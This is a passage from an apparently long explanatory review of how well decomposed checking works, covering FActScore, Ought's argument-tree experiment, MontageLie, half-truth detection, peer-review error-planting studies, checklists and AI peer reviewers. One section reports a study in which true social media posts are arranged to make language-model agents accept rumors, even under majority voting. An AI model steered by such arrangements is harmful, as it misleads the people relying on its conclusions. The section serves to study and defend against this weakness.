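The estimate depends on each wrong option being equally likely to be the one excluded. If a hospital tried to save time by asking specialists mainly about causes that look unlikely, they would rule out the AI's wrong answers less often, because those would tend to be plausible. If the share ruled out fell from 8% to 4%, the estimate would rise to 88% with no change in the AI. The estimate would fall to about 73% if specialists wrongly said no to 5% of the patients who did belong to their field.

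The method measures an AI system over many questions and doesn't show which of its remaining answers are wrong. A health service could use it to choose between AI systems, but the manager couldn't rely on it to decide whether to trust this memo.

The method also needs somebody to draw up the options, and that person has to know enough about chest pain to notice when the list is incomplete. If a patient's chest pain comes from a panic attack and all four of the AI's possible answers are wrong, any specialist the hospital asks will correctly say no to the one answer they are judging. That will be the AI's answer only a quarter of the time, so the formula will treat the AI as correct for 25% of such patients. Since the hospital asks only one specialist per patient, it won't see that all four would have said no.

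## Whether every faulty whole contains a faulty part

A hospital that asks one specialist per patient can miss a wrong diagnosis even when every specialist answers correctly. Checking work in parts carries a similar risk. It is safe only if every faulty whole contains at least one faulty part and whoever checks that part can see the fault. The heart-failure memo has a faulty part, citation 23, but its omission of the sixth trial is a fault that lies in none of its parts.

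In a strict proof, a faulty whole always contains a faulty part. If the starting points are true and every step follows with certainty, the conclusion is true, so a false conclusion means that at least one starting point or step is wrong. Most arguments, however, have steps that are only probable. Suppose an argument has 14 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 14 are right is 0.95¹⁴, or just under 49%. A checker who judges each step separately will find nothing to object to, although the argument probably contains an error.

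Fact-checking is a good test of the condition, because researchers have measured both what claim-by-claim checking catches and what it lets through.

### Checking text one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used method for checking long texts. They found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people mixed supported and unsupported information, which made a single verdict per sentence too crude. Their method has three steps:

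1. A model splits the text into *atomic facts*, which are short statements containing one piece of information each.
2. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support the fact.
3. The score is the percentage of facts that the source supports.

The automated version estimated the human scores with an error rate below 2%. It graded 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand at $4 each. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% at the time. Delegation therefore worked well for checking simple facts about people, even with 2023 models.

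Using the score means assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The drug memo does not meet them, since trials disagree and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication year.

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to veterinary questions and weights each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong, instead of treating all claims as equally important. A model rates that harm from 1 to 5, and the weight is the rating raised to the power 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. Suppose an answer makes nine harmless claims, each rated 1, that its sources support, and recommends one dangerous dose, rated 5, that they don't.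 The answer scores 90% with equal weights and about 15% with harm weights.

Weighting the claims doesn't help with missing ones. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less. The heart-failure memo would score higher without the sentence with citation 23, but adding an accurate account of the sixth trial would hardly change its score.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

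FActScore checks facts but not the reasoning that connects them. In a 2020 experiment, Ought had people check the reasoning too:

1. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert built an argument for the claim, with subclaims supporting it and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim.
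3. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine the argument.
4. Judges saw one step of the argument without the others, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step.
5. The method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including some on simpler versions of the trees. When judges saw a claim with no evidence, their median estimate was 50%, so they were not relying on what they already knew.

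After seeing the results, Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates for each step, such as by taking the lowest or the median, and how high the result had to be. The best settings accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, for a *precision* of 91%. But they accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, for a *recall* of 42%. Overall, 69% of the verdicts were right.

| Estimate used for each step | Has to exceed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
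|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (roughly the lowest) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting everything would have been right 51% of the time, so the last row is hardly better than not checking. The best row has only 11 accepted claims, so its true precision could be only about 60%, and new arguments might need different settings.

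The result was brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, with an average estimate above 50% for most steps even when experts considered the claim false. To get around this, the best settings in effect give the most doubtful judge a veto. This rejects many bad arguments, but it also rejects a good one whenever a single judge misreads a step.

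Ought examined the nine false claims accepted under the settings in the third row. For eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None showed that the politics excited the reviewer, who was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and there was no quote to show that something was missing.

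That argument did contain a faulty part, the step from the subclaims to the claim, but the judges missed it. Another false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, is more troubling for decomposition. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from other passages but not from any short quote. In cases like this, according to Ought, a claim looks more than 60% likely given a quote but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quote can reason well and still accept the claim.

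Splitting can also hide good evidence. One reviewer conveyed admiration for a film by describing its scenes at length, but no single sentence praised it. Under the same settings, the method rejected 12 true claims, six of them partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect.

Ought suggested letting opponents write rebuttals in their own words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tested either. It is also unclear whether the subclaims helped. Trees that went straight from quotes to the claim reached 65% accuracy with their own best settings, which is too close to the 69% for trees with subclaims to establish a difference.

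### True statements in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) created texts whose statements are all true but whose story is false. In their example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A version that mentions the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. Every event happened, so a checker who looks them up one by one will approve them all.

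The MontageLie test has 1,303 sets of texts based on summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story with the events in the new order. People inspected 200 of these stories and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

A checker's score on MontageLie is the percent chance that it rates a true summary above a false one, so guessing scores 50. FActScore, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it compared the whole text with the original. This whole-text score fell from 68.77 on the most heavily shuffled stories to 58.57 on the most lightly shuffled, while FActScore stayed near 50 throughout.

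A better model would probably not fix claim-by-claim checking here, because splitting the text into claims removes the order of events before any checking begins. The exception would be a splitter that wrote the order into the claims, as in "Amy went out with John after she and Mike broke up." A better model could help more with checking the text as a whole. Among the Qwen models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the smallest scored 50.90 and the largest 63.49. All the models in the study are small or old by now, and even the best score was poor.

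Later work suggests the underlying weakness has persisted. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 models true social media posts selected and arranged to suggest a rumor. Twelve accepted more than 65% of the rumors, although no post established any of them. In one case, the posts said that a police officer was present when an attack began and, later, that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim.

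Adding more checkers to read the same posts did not solve the problem, which fits the earlier evidence on shared blind spots. Acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote among five copies of a model, and after another model reviewed the posts and the copies' reports.

Unlike in MontageLie, the models had no original text to compare the posts with, and the rumors were unsupported but not necessarily false. Still, the models read all the posts together, so reading everything is not enough to guard against a misleading arrangement.

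### Parts that hold separately but not together

Suppose the heart-failure memo said, "In a year-long trial of patients over 75, drug B reduced hospital stays," and cited three trials. One lasted a year, one enrolled patients over 75, and one found fewer hospital stays. A clerk could find a source for every part of the sentence, although no trial supports the whole sentence.

Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this *patchwork aggregation* in *The Warrant Gap*. They tested a system that splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for a quote to support each part that applies. They compared it with asking the same model about the whole claim, using three small models and four sets of claims. Splitting lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons, in the worst case from 88.7% to 61.1%.

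Much of the damage came from forcing every claim into the same six slots. When Dey and Collomosse instead split claims into atomic facts, as FActScore does, they got better results than without splitting in four of eight comparisons, and the largest loss was about 5 points. So splitting doesn't have to make a checker less accurate, but it doesn't reliably help either.

Asking about the whole claim has a drawback too, because the model may quote evidence that doesn't establish the claim. In one test, a model that judged whole claims gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time. But when it called a claim supported, an automated check found that the quoted evidence established the claim in only 29.7% of cases. An expert trying to confirm its verdicts would often be reading the wrong passage.

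Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the conditions under which splitting helps. They took 399 complex claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators judge each part and mark the evidence for it. A model then decided whether the whole claim was true, with different kinds of help:

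| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

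Guessing would score just under 0.5, so none of these results is good. Splitting clearly helped only when people had already matched the evidence to each part and judged every part correctly. Those steps are the hardest and most expensive, and delegation is supposed to make them cheaper. In the last row, which is closest to how an automatic system would work, splitting made the model no more useful than guessing.

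The result in the fifth row suggests that matched evidence can make up for some wrong verdicts, but scores varied a lot between runs. Qwen3-14B made all the final decisions, and a stronger model might do better with imperfect help.

Wrong verdicts on the parts harmed the final decision more than "unverified" verdicts did. Akhter and colleagues also tried a smaller network, which did worse than Qwen at judging the parts, with an F1 score of 0.46 against 0.57. With matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same result for whole claims, 0.584 against 0.596. It answered "unverified" for 35% of the parts, compared with 16% for Qwen, so it misled the final decision less often. But it recognized only about 4% of the false parts. A clerk who may answer "I can't tell" is therefore safer than one who has to guess, as long as somebody follows up on those answers.

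### Half-truths and missing context

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a statement that is factually correct but misleading because of what it leaves out, and reports that existing fact-checking systems struggle with half-truths. For example, a politician who says that unemployment fell last year, without mentioning that it rose in each of the five years before, has made only one atomic claim, and it is true.

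Professional fact-checkers often meet such claims. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) reports that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated 22% of the national claims it checked "Half True". Among campaign advertisements, 32% received that rating and 18% received one of the two lowest. The figures are old, and the rating also covers exaggerated claims, but they suggest that a checker who looks only for false statements would miss much of what misleads voters.

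An omission leaves no trace in the text, so a checker has to compare the text with something else. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a news story with articles on similar topics from the previous three days. A language model reads a sentence from the story and one from another article, then describes whether the story seems to have left something out and why. For example, the story might have played down the political motives behind an event. Adding this information to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by 5.4 points on average. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also writes out the missing fact, so that the system can reason about its content.

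Both methods depend on another article containing the missing fact, and on the search finding it. They would reveal the memo's missing trial only if another review of the two drugs had included it.

A checker can also miss a misleading omission when it has the missing context at hand. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a news preview, such as a headline with a picture, gave a misleading impression of the full story. Openly available models often failed to compare the two. Training helped a great deal, and a model with 8 billion parameters then did at least as well as one with 235 billion. Most of the misleading previews had a local gap, such as missing background, rather than a wholesale change to the story.

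Models can sometimes detect that a message may mislead without being able to identify how. In *RCMN* (2026), models given only a claim and some context could often recover how readers would interpret the claim and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, especially when that depended on missing information. *RCMN* recommends using such models for a first check that takes few resources and guides the search for more evidence.

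### Three ways to repair decomposition

#### Restoring context

A claim can lose its meaning when a program extracts it from a text. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence produces three claims: that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Two of the three are true, so the sentence scores 67% even though it is badly wrong.

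Putting the context back into each claim makes all three mention the 1930s, so all three are false, including the one meant to check only whether Tarantino was a director. Wanner and colleagues therefore show the checker two versions of each claim, a short one to judge and a longer one that explains what it refers to. This changed about 17% of the verdicts on a set of biographies, nearly all of them from false to true. It mainly prevents false alarms, such as when a checker rejects a claim because it can't tell who "she" is.

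The added context can also be wrong. In one case it gave a Mexican wrestler the real name of a different wrestler, though the checker still handled the case correctly. The average score for the same biographies ranged from 33% to 62%, depending on how the researchers split the text, restored the context and checked the claims. Readers can learn little from such a score unless they know how the checker produced it.

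A reader can know what a claim refers to without knowing what would make it true. "B reduces hospital stays" names the drug, but not the patients, the period or what the researchers counted as a hospital stay. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to turn a claim into a checkable one. At present, someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the checkable version keeps the author's meaning.

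#### Checking the order

Zheng and colleagues proposed a repair for false stories like the one about Amy. Their DoveScore separates events from descriptions, checks them all, and then compares the order of the true events with the order in the original:

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of facts that are events, E the share of events that are true, D the share of descriptions that are true, and O the share of pairs of events in the right order. On MontageLie, this method scored 65.25, compared with 50.45 for FActScore. Having the same model read the whole text scored only about one point lower, and it did slightly better on the most lightly shuffled stories, at 58.57 against 57.87.

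The formula shows why light shuffling is a problem. If a story has ten events and ten true descriptions, the events form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighboring events puts only one pair in the wrong order. O is then 44/45, and the story scores 98.9%. Yet that swap may turn a cause into an effect. The method also checks only order, so it would not detect a false cause implied by a story that kept the right order.

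#### Reading the whole once

Another repair is to split the claim, gather evidence for each part, and then check whether the evidence supports the whole claim. When Dey and Collomosse added this last step to their six-slot system, the system regained 53.2% of the accuracy it had lost through splitting. A further check with fixed rules reduced patchwork errors on all four sets of claims.

The final reading can reject a bad combination of quotes, but it cannot add a quote that the earlier steps did not select. Many of the remaining errors involved evidence about the wrong person, event or property. Dey and Collomosse also say their method does not solve omitted context, because the passages the system selected may seem to support the claim only when read without the rest of the document.

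Hu and colleagues tried a stricter final check on the misleading posts. Their monitor determines whether any single post directly supports the conclusion, ignoring anything the reader would have to assume. Giving models the result made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model and test.

This works better for simple claims that one post could establish, such as the number of hostages, than for conclusions that rest on several pieces of evidence. The memo's recommendation that the health service buy drug B doesn't appear in any trial, so a monitor like this would flag it whether it was right or wrong. A cardiologist would still have to judge whether it follows from the trials.

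## Which errors experts, checklists and machines catch in research papers

Scientific journals routinely ask experts for this kind of judgment. In *peer review*, an editor asks a few researchers who know a manuscript's subject whether its methods and evidence support its conclusions. Researchers have tested peer review by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. They have also randomly assigned manuscripts to different kinds of review to see what a specialist or a checklist adds.

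### How many planted errors reviewers find

Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors; 16% found none, and nobody found more than five (Smith 1997, *Peer review*).

A larger experiment at the same journal had a similar result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper made only a slight difference. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

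The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomization, meaning that the trial did not assign patients to treatments properly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. A reviewer probably has to know something that isn't in the paper to notice these errors, as with the sixth trial missing from the heart-failure memo.

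Reviewers may have noticed more errors than the counts show. One reviewer, who didn't know the paper was part of a *BMJ* experiment, later recalled in *Times Higher Education* listing three fatal flaws, offering to look for more, and never hearing back. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, so a short list can still be a good review. But this doesn't fully explain the low counts, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

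Journals use several reviewers, which helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of catching each of the nine major errors in the first paper, three independent reviewers would together find 5.7 on average. If instead three of the errors were easy, with a 60% chance each, and six were hard, with a 13% chance each, one reviewer would still find 2.58 on average, but three would find only 4.9. They would catch nearly all the easy errors and about two of the hard ones.

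### Contradictions that a program can find

Recognizing biased randomization takes some knowledge of research methods, but finding other errors only takes arithmetic. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published paper about a stem-cell treatment for heart failure that contained at least 39 contradictions. For example, one group had 200 patients, so any percentage of the group had to be a multiple of 0.5, but the stem-cell paper reported that 18.1% had a certain condition. Elsewhere, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

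In one study, 260 people, from medical students to professors, were asked to look for discrepancies in a paper's tables and figures. They missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure severity that has no negative values. Half the readers were medical students, but experience helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

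Subtracting 1,546 from 1,539 is a mechanical check, but the instruction to look for discrepancies doesn't specify it. Only 30% of the readers said they had searched both main tables for discrepancies. Many had compared the two groups of patients or looked for possible conclusions, which is how people normally read a paper. A program would redo every subtraction in the tables, so there is little reason to give this job to an expert.

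Programs can also check statistical tests. The chi-square test, for example, produces a statistic that anyone can use to calculate the P value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. If a paper uses the simplest version of the test and reports a statistic of 1.70 and a P value of 0.30, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because 1.70 corresponds to a P value of 0.19. The program statcheck does such calculations for papers that report their tests in psychology's standard format.

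Finding the contradiction doesn't show whether it matters. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* mentions a misprint of 1.70 for 1.07. A statistic of 1.07 gives a P value of 0.30, so in a case like the one above the conclusion would be unaffected. The same misprint in a relative risk would turn a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase, and somebody might later use the wrong figure in a policy analysis. The commentary adds that peer reviewers seldom have the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis.

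Contradictions may also be a sign of deeper problems. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. The retracted reports contained 348 discrepancies, with a median of four per report, and the unretracted reports contained 131, with a median of zero.

A program could therefore pick out suspicious papers for an expert to read, but it would also pick out many others. About three quarters of the retracted reports had at least two discrepancies, but about a quarter of the unretracted ones had at least five. If ten in every 1,000 reports deserved retraction, flagging every report with two or more discrepancies would catch seven or eight of the ten, along with at least about 250 others.

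### Adding a statistician or a checklist

Most of a reviewer's work is harder to automate than this. An editor who wants it done better can bring in a specialist or give the existing reviewers a list of what to check. Medical journals already have such a list, called CONSORT, for reports of randomized trials.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested statistical reviewers and reporting checklists in one trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Two clinical reviewers read every manuscript. The researchers randomly chose about half the manuscripts to go to a statistical reviewer as well. Separately, they chose about half to have their clinical reviewers sent a reporting checklist, with a letter suggesting its use. Two evaluators who did not know which manuscripts had been assigned a statistical reviewer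 or a checklist scored 115 manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

Adding a statistical reviewer raised the scores by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist raised them by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Manuscripts in the two groups without a statistical reviewer improved by an average of 4.5 and 4.7 points, while those in the two groups with one improved by 9.1 and 11.3. The statistical reviewer therefore roughly doubled the improvement from peer review, although the manuscripts started with an average score of only 84.5.

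Some of the gain may have come from having a third reader, since no group received an extra clinical reviewer for comparison. The largest improvements were in the description of quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design, which suggests that the specialist's knowledge mattered. But organization and style also improved, and any careful reader might have helped with those. Nearly half the statistical reviewers had their degrees in medicine, biology or psychology, so the role did not require a degree in statistics.

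*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined this trial with an earlier one. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistical reviewer improved quality by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If scores follow a bell curve, the average manuscript with a statistical reviewer would score higher than about 72% of those without one. In two trials of checklists, covering 152 manuscripts, quality was 0.19 standard deviations higher with a checklist, which could again be chance. The same research team ran all these trials at the same journal, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

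These scores measure how clearly and completely a manuscript reports its research. They don't show how many errors the statistical reviewers caught or whether the research was any good.

### Giving someone the checklist as a job

Cobo and colleagues did not ask the reviewers whether they had used the checklist, and many may have ignored it. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tried a more specific request. They emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each, and asked them to check the items and request whatever was missing. They ran two trials of this approach, analyzing 243 published trial reports from seven journals in one and 178 published trial plans in the other.

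In the first trial, the published reports covered 69.3% of the items adequately when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In the second, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals rule out improvements of more than about 8 percentage points in the first trial and 6 in the second.

The results were better when somebody else did the checking. In Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, a PhD student with a background in statistics who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years checked manuscripts at *BMJ Open* for eight items from CONSORT. He wrote a report asking the authors for each missing detail and giving an example of a good answer, and the editor sent it to them with the ordinary reviews.

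After revision, manuscripts that had received his report adequately covered an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. After adjusting for differences at the start, the gain was 1.43 items. But the trial had only 24 manuscripts, and the journal rejected six of them before revision, so the researchers had to estimate the final scores of those six. Under the most pessimistic estimates, the gain disappears.

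In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave a similar job to 119 people who had never reviewed a trial report, most of them physicians. After a short online course, each used a tool to check one manuscript. The tool broke eight CONSORT topics into specific questions and included a question about whether the trial's main outcome matched the one its authors had registered in advance. Two experienced researchers judged the same manuscripts to provide the correct answers.

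| Who applied the list | How they received it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reviewers (Cobo and colleagues) | As an enclosure, with a suggestion to use it | 0.9 points better on a scale from 36 to 180, possibly by chance |
| Reviewers at seven journals (Speich and colleagues) | In an email, on top of the usual review | 69.3% of items adequate, against 66.6% |
| A PhD student (Blanco and colleagues) | As his only task for each manuscript | 7.0 of 8 items adequate, against 5.7 |
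| First-time reviewers (Chauvin and colleagues) | As their only task, with training and a tool | Found 86% of incompletely reported topics, against 20% for the journals' reviewers |

All four studies used similar lists, so the gain seems to come mainly from making the check somebody's main task. Reviewers who are weighing a paper's methods and importance may have little attention left for ten more items. In the last two rows, the checkers were also trained on the list, and authors or editors could act directly on their specific findings.

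The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive. No study gave the same people the same job with and without a checklist, and Chauvin and colleagues did not assign the manuscripts at random. The journals' reviewers in their study had not been specifically asked to check these topics. Blanco and colleagues also mention a trial in which a statistician did an extra review of manuscripts for the journal, using reporting guidelines, and the benefit was smaller than the researchers had expected.

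The delegated checks took time and produced false alarms. The PhD student spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript, or about an hour for each additional item that authors ended up reporting adequately. Across all nine topics, the first-time reviewers found 352 of 421 faults and raised 241 false alarms, while the journals' reviewers found 80 faults and raised 131 false alarms.

When the journals' reviewers complained about one of these topics, they were right 38% of the time. Since 39% of all the topics were faulty, picking topics at random would have been right about as often. The first-time reviewers' complaints were right 59% of the time.

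The first-time reviewers' accuracy depended on the checklist item. For trial registration, which mostly means looking for a registration number, they caught 89% of the faults and wrongly rejected 5% of the adequate reports. For side effects and other harms, they caught 97% of the faults but also rejected 44 of the 48 adequate reports. The tool counted a topic as incomplete if any detail was missing, whereas the experienced researchers used their own judgment and objected only if the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a review of the evidence.

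### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can have a single task too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors of four types:

- **Numbers:** for example, an abstract gives a slightly different figure from the main text, or percentages add up to more than 100.
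- **Mathematics:** for example, a term in an equation has the wrong sign.
- **Citations:** for example, the paper misquotes a value from an earlier study or reverses its conclusion.
- **General issues:** for example, the abstract contradicts the rest of the paper.

The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Each system reviewed the original paper and three altered copies, which usually had one error of each type apiece. Three AI models from different companies then voted on whether a review had identified each planted error. All three agreed 93.5% of the time, but a person checked the verdicts for only one paper.

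| Type of error | Highest detection rate in astrophysics | Highest detection rate in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 91.1% (Claude Code) | 91.1% (Skepthical and GPT-5.5) |
| Mathematics | 75.6% (GPT-5.5) | 91.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| General issues | 82.2% (Skepthical) | 84.4% (Skepthical and GPT-5.5) |
| Citations | 46.7% (Skepthical) | 60.0% (Claude Code) |
| All types | 70.6% (Skepthical) | 81.1% (GPT-5.5) |

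No single system had all the highest rates in astrophysics. Skepthical, which the researchers built, divides the review among four modules. One retrieves and reads the cited papers, another checks equations with algebra software, a third recalculates numbers by running code, and the fourth uses several AI models to look for general issues. Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that can run programs and fetch papers, and GPT-5.5 is a model from OpenAI.

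Citation errors were the hardest to find because they usually can't be detected from the paper alone. A reviewer can see a reversed equation or an impossible percentage in the text, but may not notice a false account of an earlier study without reading that study. Skepthical missed more than half the citation errors in astrophysics, even though it had to read the cited papers.

Without reading the cited papers, some systems found far more citation errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 58% in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper, but only four of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better. For a specialized medical memo, it would be safer to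 have the system open the sources.

### Having a tool and having to use it

The instructions made a large difference. Zubeldia and colleagues first asked several systems for a referee report in a single sentence, then gave them detailed instructions on what to check. For the models without tools, these instructions ran to 978 lines.

| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
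|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code found fewer errors than the same model without tools. In the astrophysics runs, it read the paper and replied without writing any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found more of the numerical and mathematical errors than the model without tools. Its detection rate rose by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical errors. In machine learning, where the papers contained less to calculate, tools made no clear difference.

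Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never retrieved a cited paper when checking astrophysics papers, though it could have. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in them, while Skepthical, which cannot skip retrieval, found 46.7%. Similarly, human reviewers benefited little from a suggested checklist and more from an assigned one. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, which may account for part of the difference between the two tools.

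Dividing the review into modules may not be necessary for every kind of error. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the detailed instructions, it found 68.9% of all errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Skepthical found 70.6% and 76.7%, and the differences could be due to chance. In astrophysics, the shorter instructions also did better than the long ones.

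### How often AI reviewers raise false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as the share of the systems' complaints about unaltered papers that were clearly wrong. In astrophysics, this share was below 9% for every system except two small models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the nine other systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three models with detailed instructions and no tools. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% and 4.0%.

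Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were clearly wrong for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

The false alarm rate can rise even when a model makes fewer false complaints. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made nine false complaints about the machine-learning papers instead of twelve, but its total number of complaints fell from 131 to 69, so its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%. The researchers also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were wrong. That could favor Skepthical, because a mistake in the module might produce a false complaint and then mark it as correct.

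False alarms add up when a conference uses AI reviewers on every paper. AAAI, whose 2026 meeting drew nearly 29,000 submissions, ran a pilot of AI-assisted review. According to Zubeldia and colleagues, the pilot's evaluation used human evaluators and was the only earlier one to include mechanical checks, but it did not measure false alarms on clean papers. Skepthical made about four clearly false complaints across 15 machine-learning papers. At that rate, it would make about 7,700 across 29,000 submissions.

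### Why other tests found AI reviewers much worse

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion, that automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers. The results from Zubeldia and colleagues suggest several reasons why tests can disagree this much.

The choice of model may matter most. Given the same papers and the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine-learning papers, found fewer than 2% of the errors even in that field. Its size may explain this, but human reviews may also be poor training data if they mention few such errors. All these models are dated, so a current system would probably find more.

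The instructions given to the model matter almost as much. Someone who tested Gemini with only a one-sentence request would have concluded that AI reviewers miss nearly nine in ten errors. With detailed instructions, the same model found about half the errors in the machine-learning papers.

The kind of error can also explain part of the disagreement. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that had a definite location and a clear right answer, such as a contradiction between two sentences. Faulty reasoning is often harder to locate. An author can describe a reasonable experiment, report the results correctly and then draw a conclusion that goes beyond them, without any single sentence being obviously false. Claim-by-claim fact-checking has the same difficulty.

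Comparing the 71% and 81% for the best AI systems with the roughly 30% for the *BMJ*'s reviewers would therefore be misleading. The *BMJ* planted errors in the methods of medical studies, and nobody gave those papers to the AI systems or gave the altered astrophysics papers to human reviewers. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, such as the mistakes OSVerify found in OpenAI's preprints.

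### The judgments that planted errors cannot test

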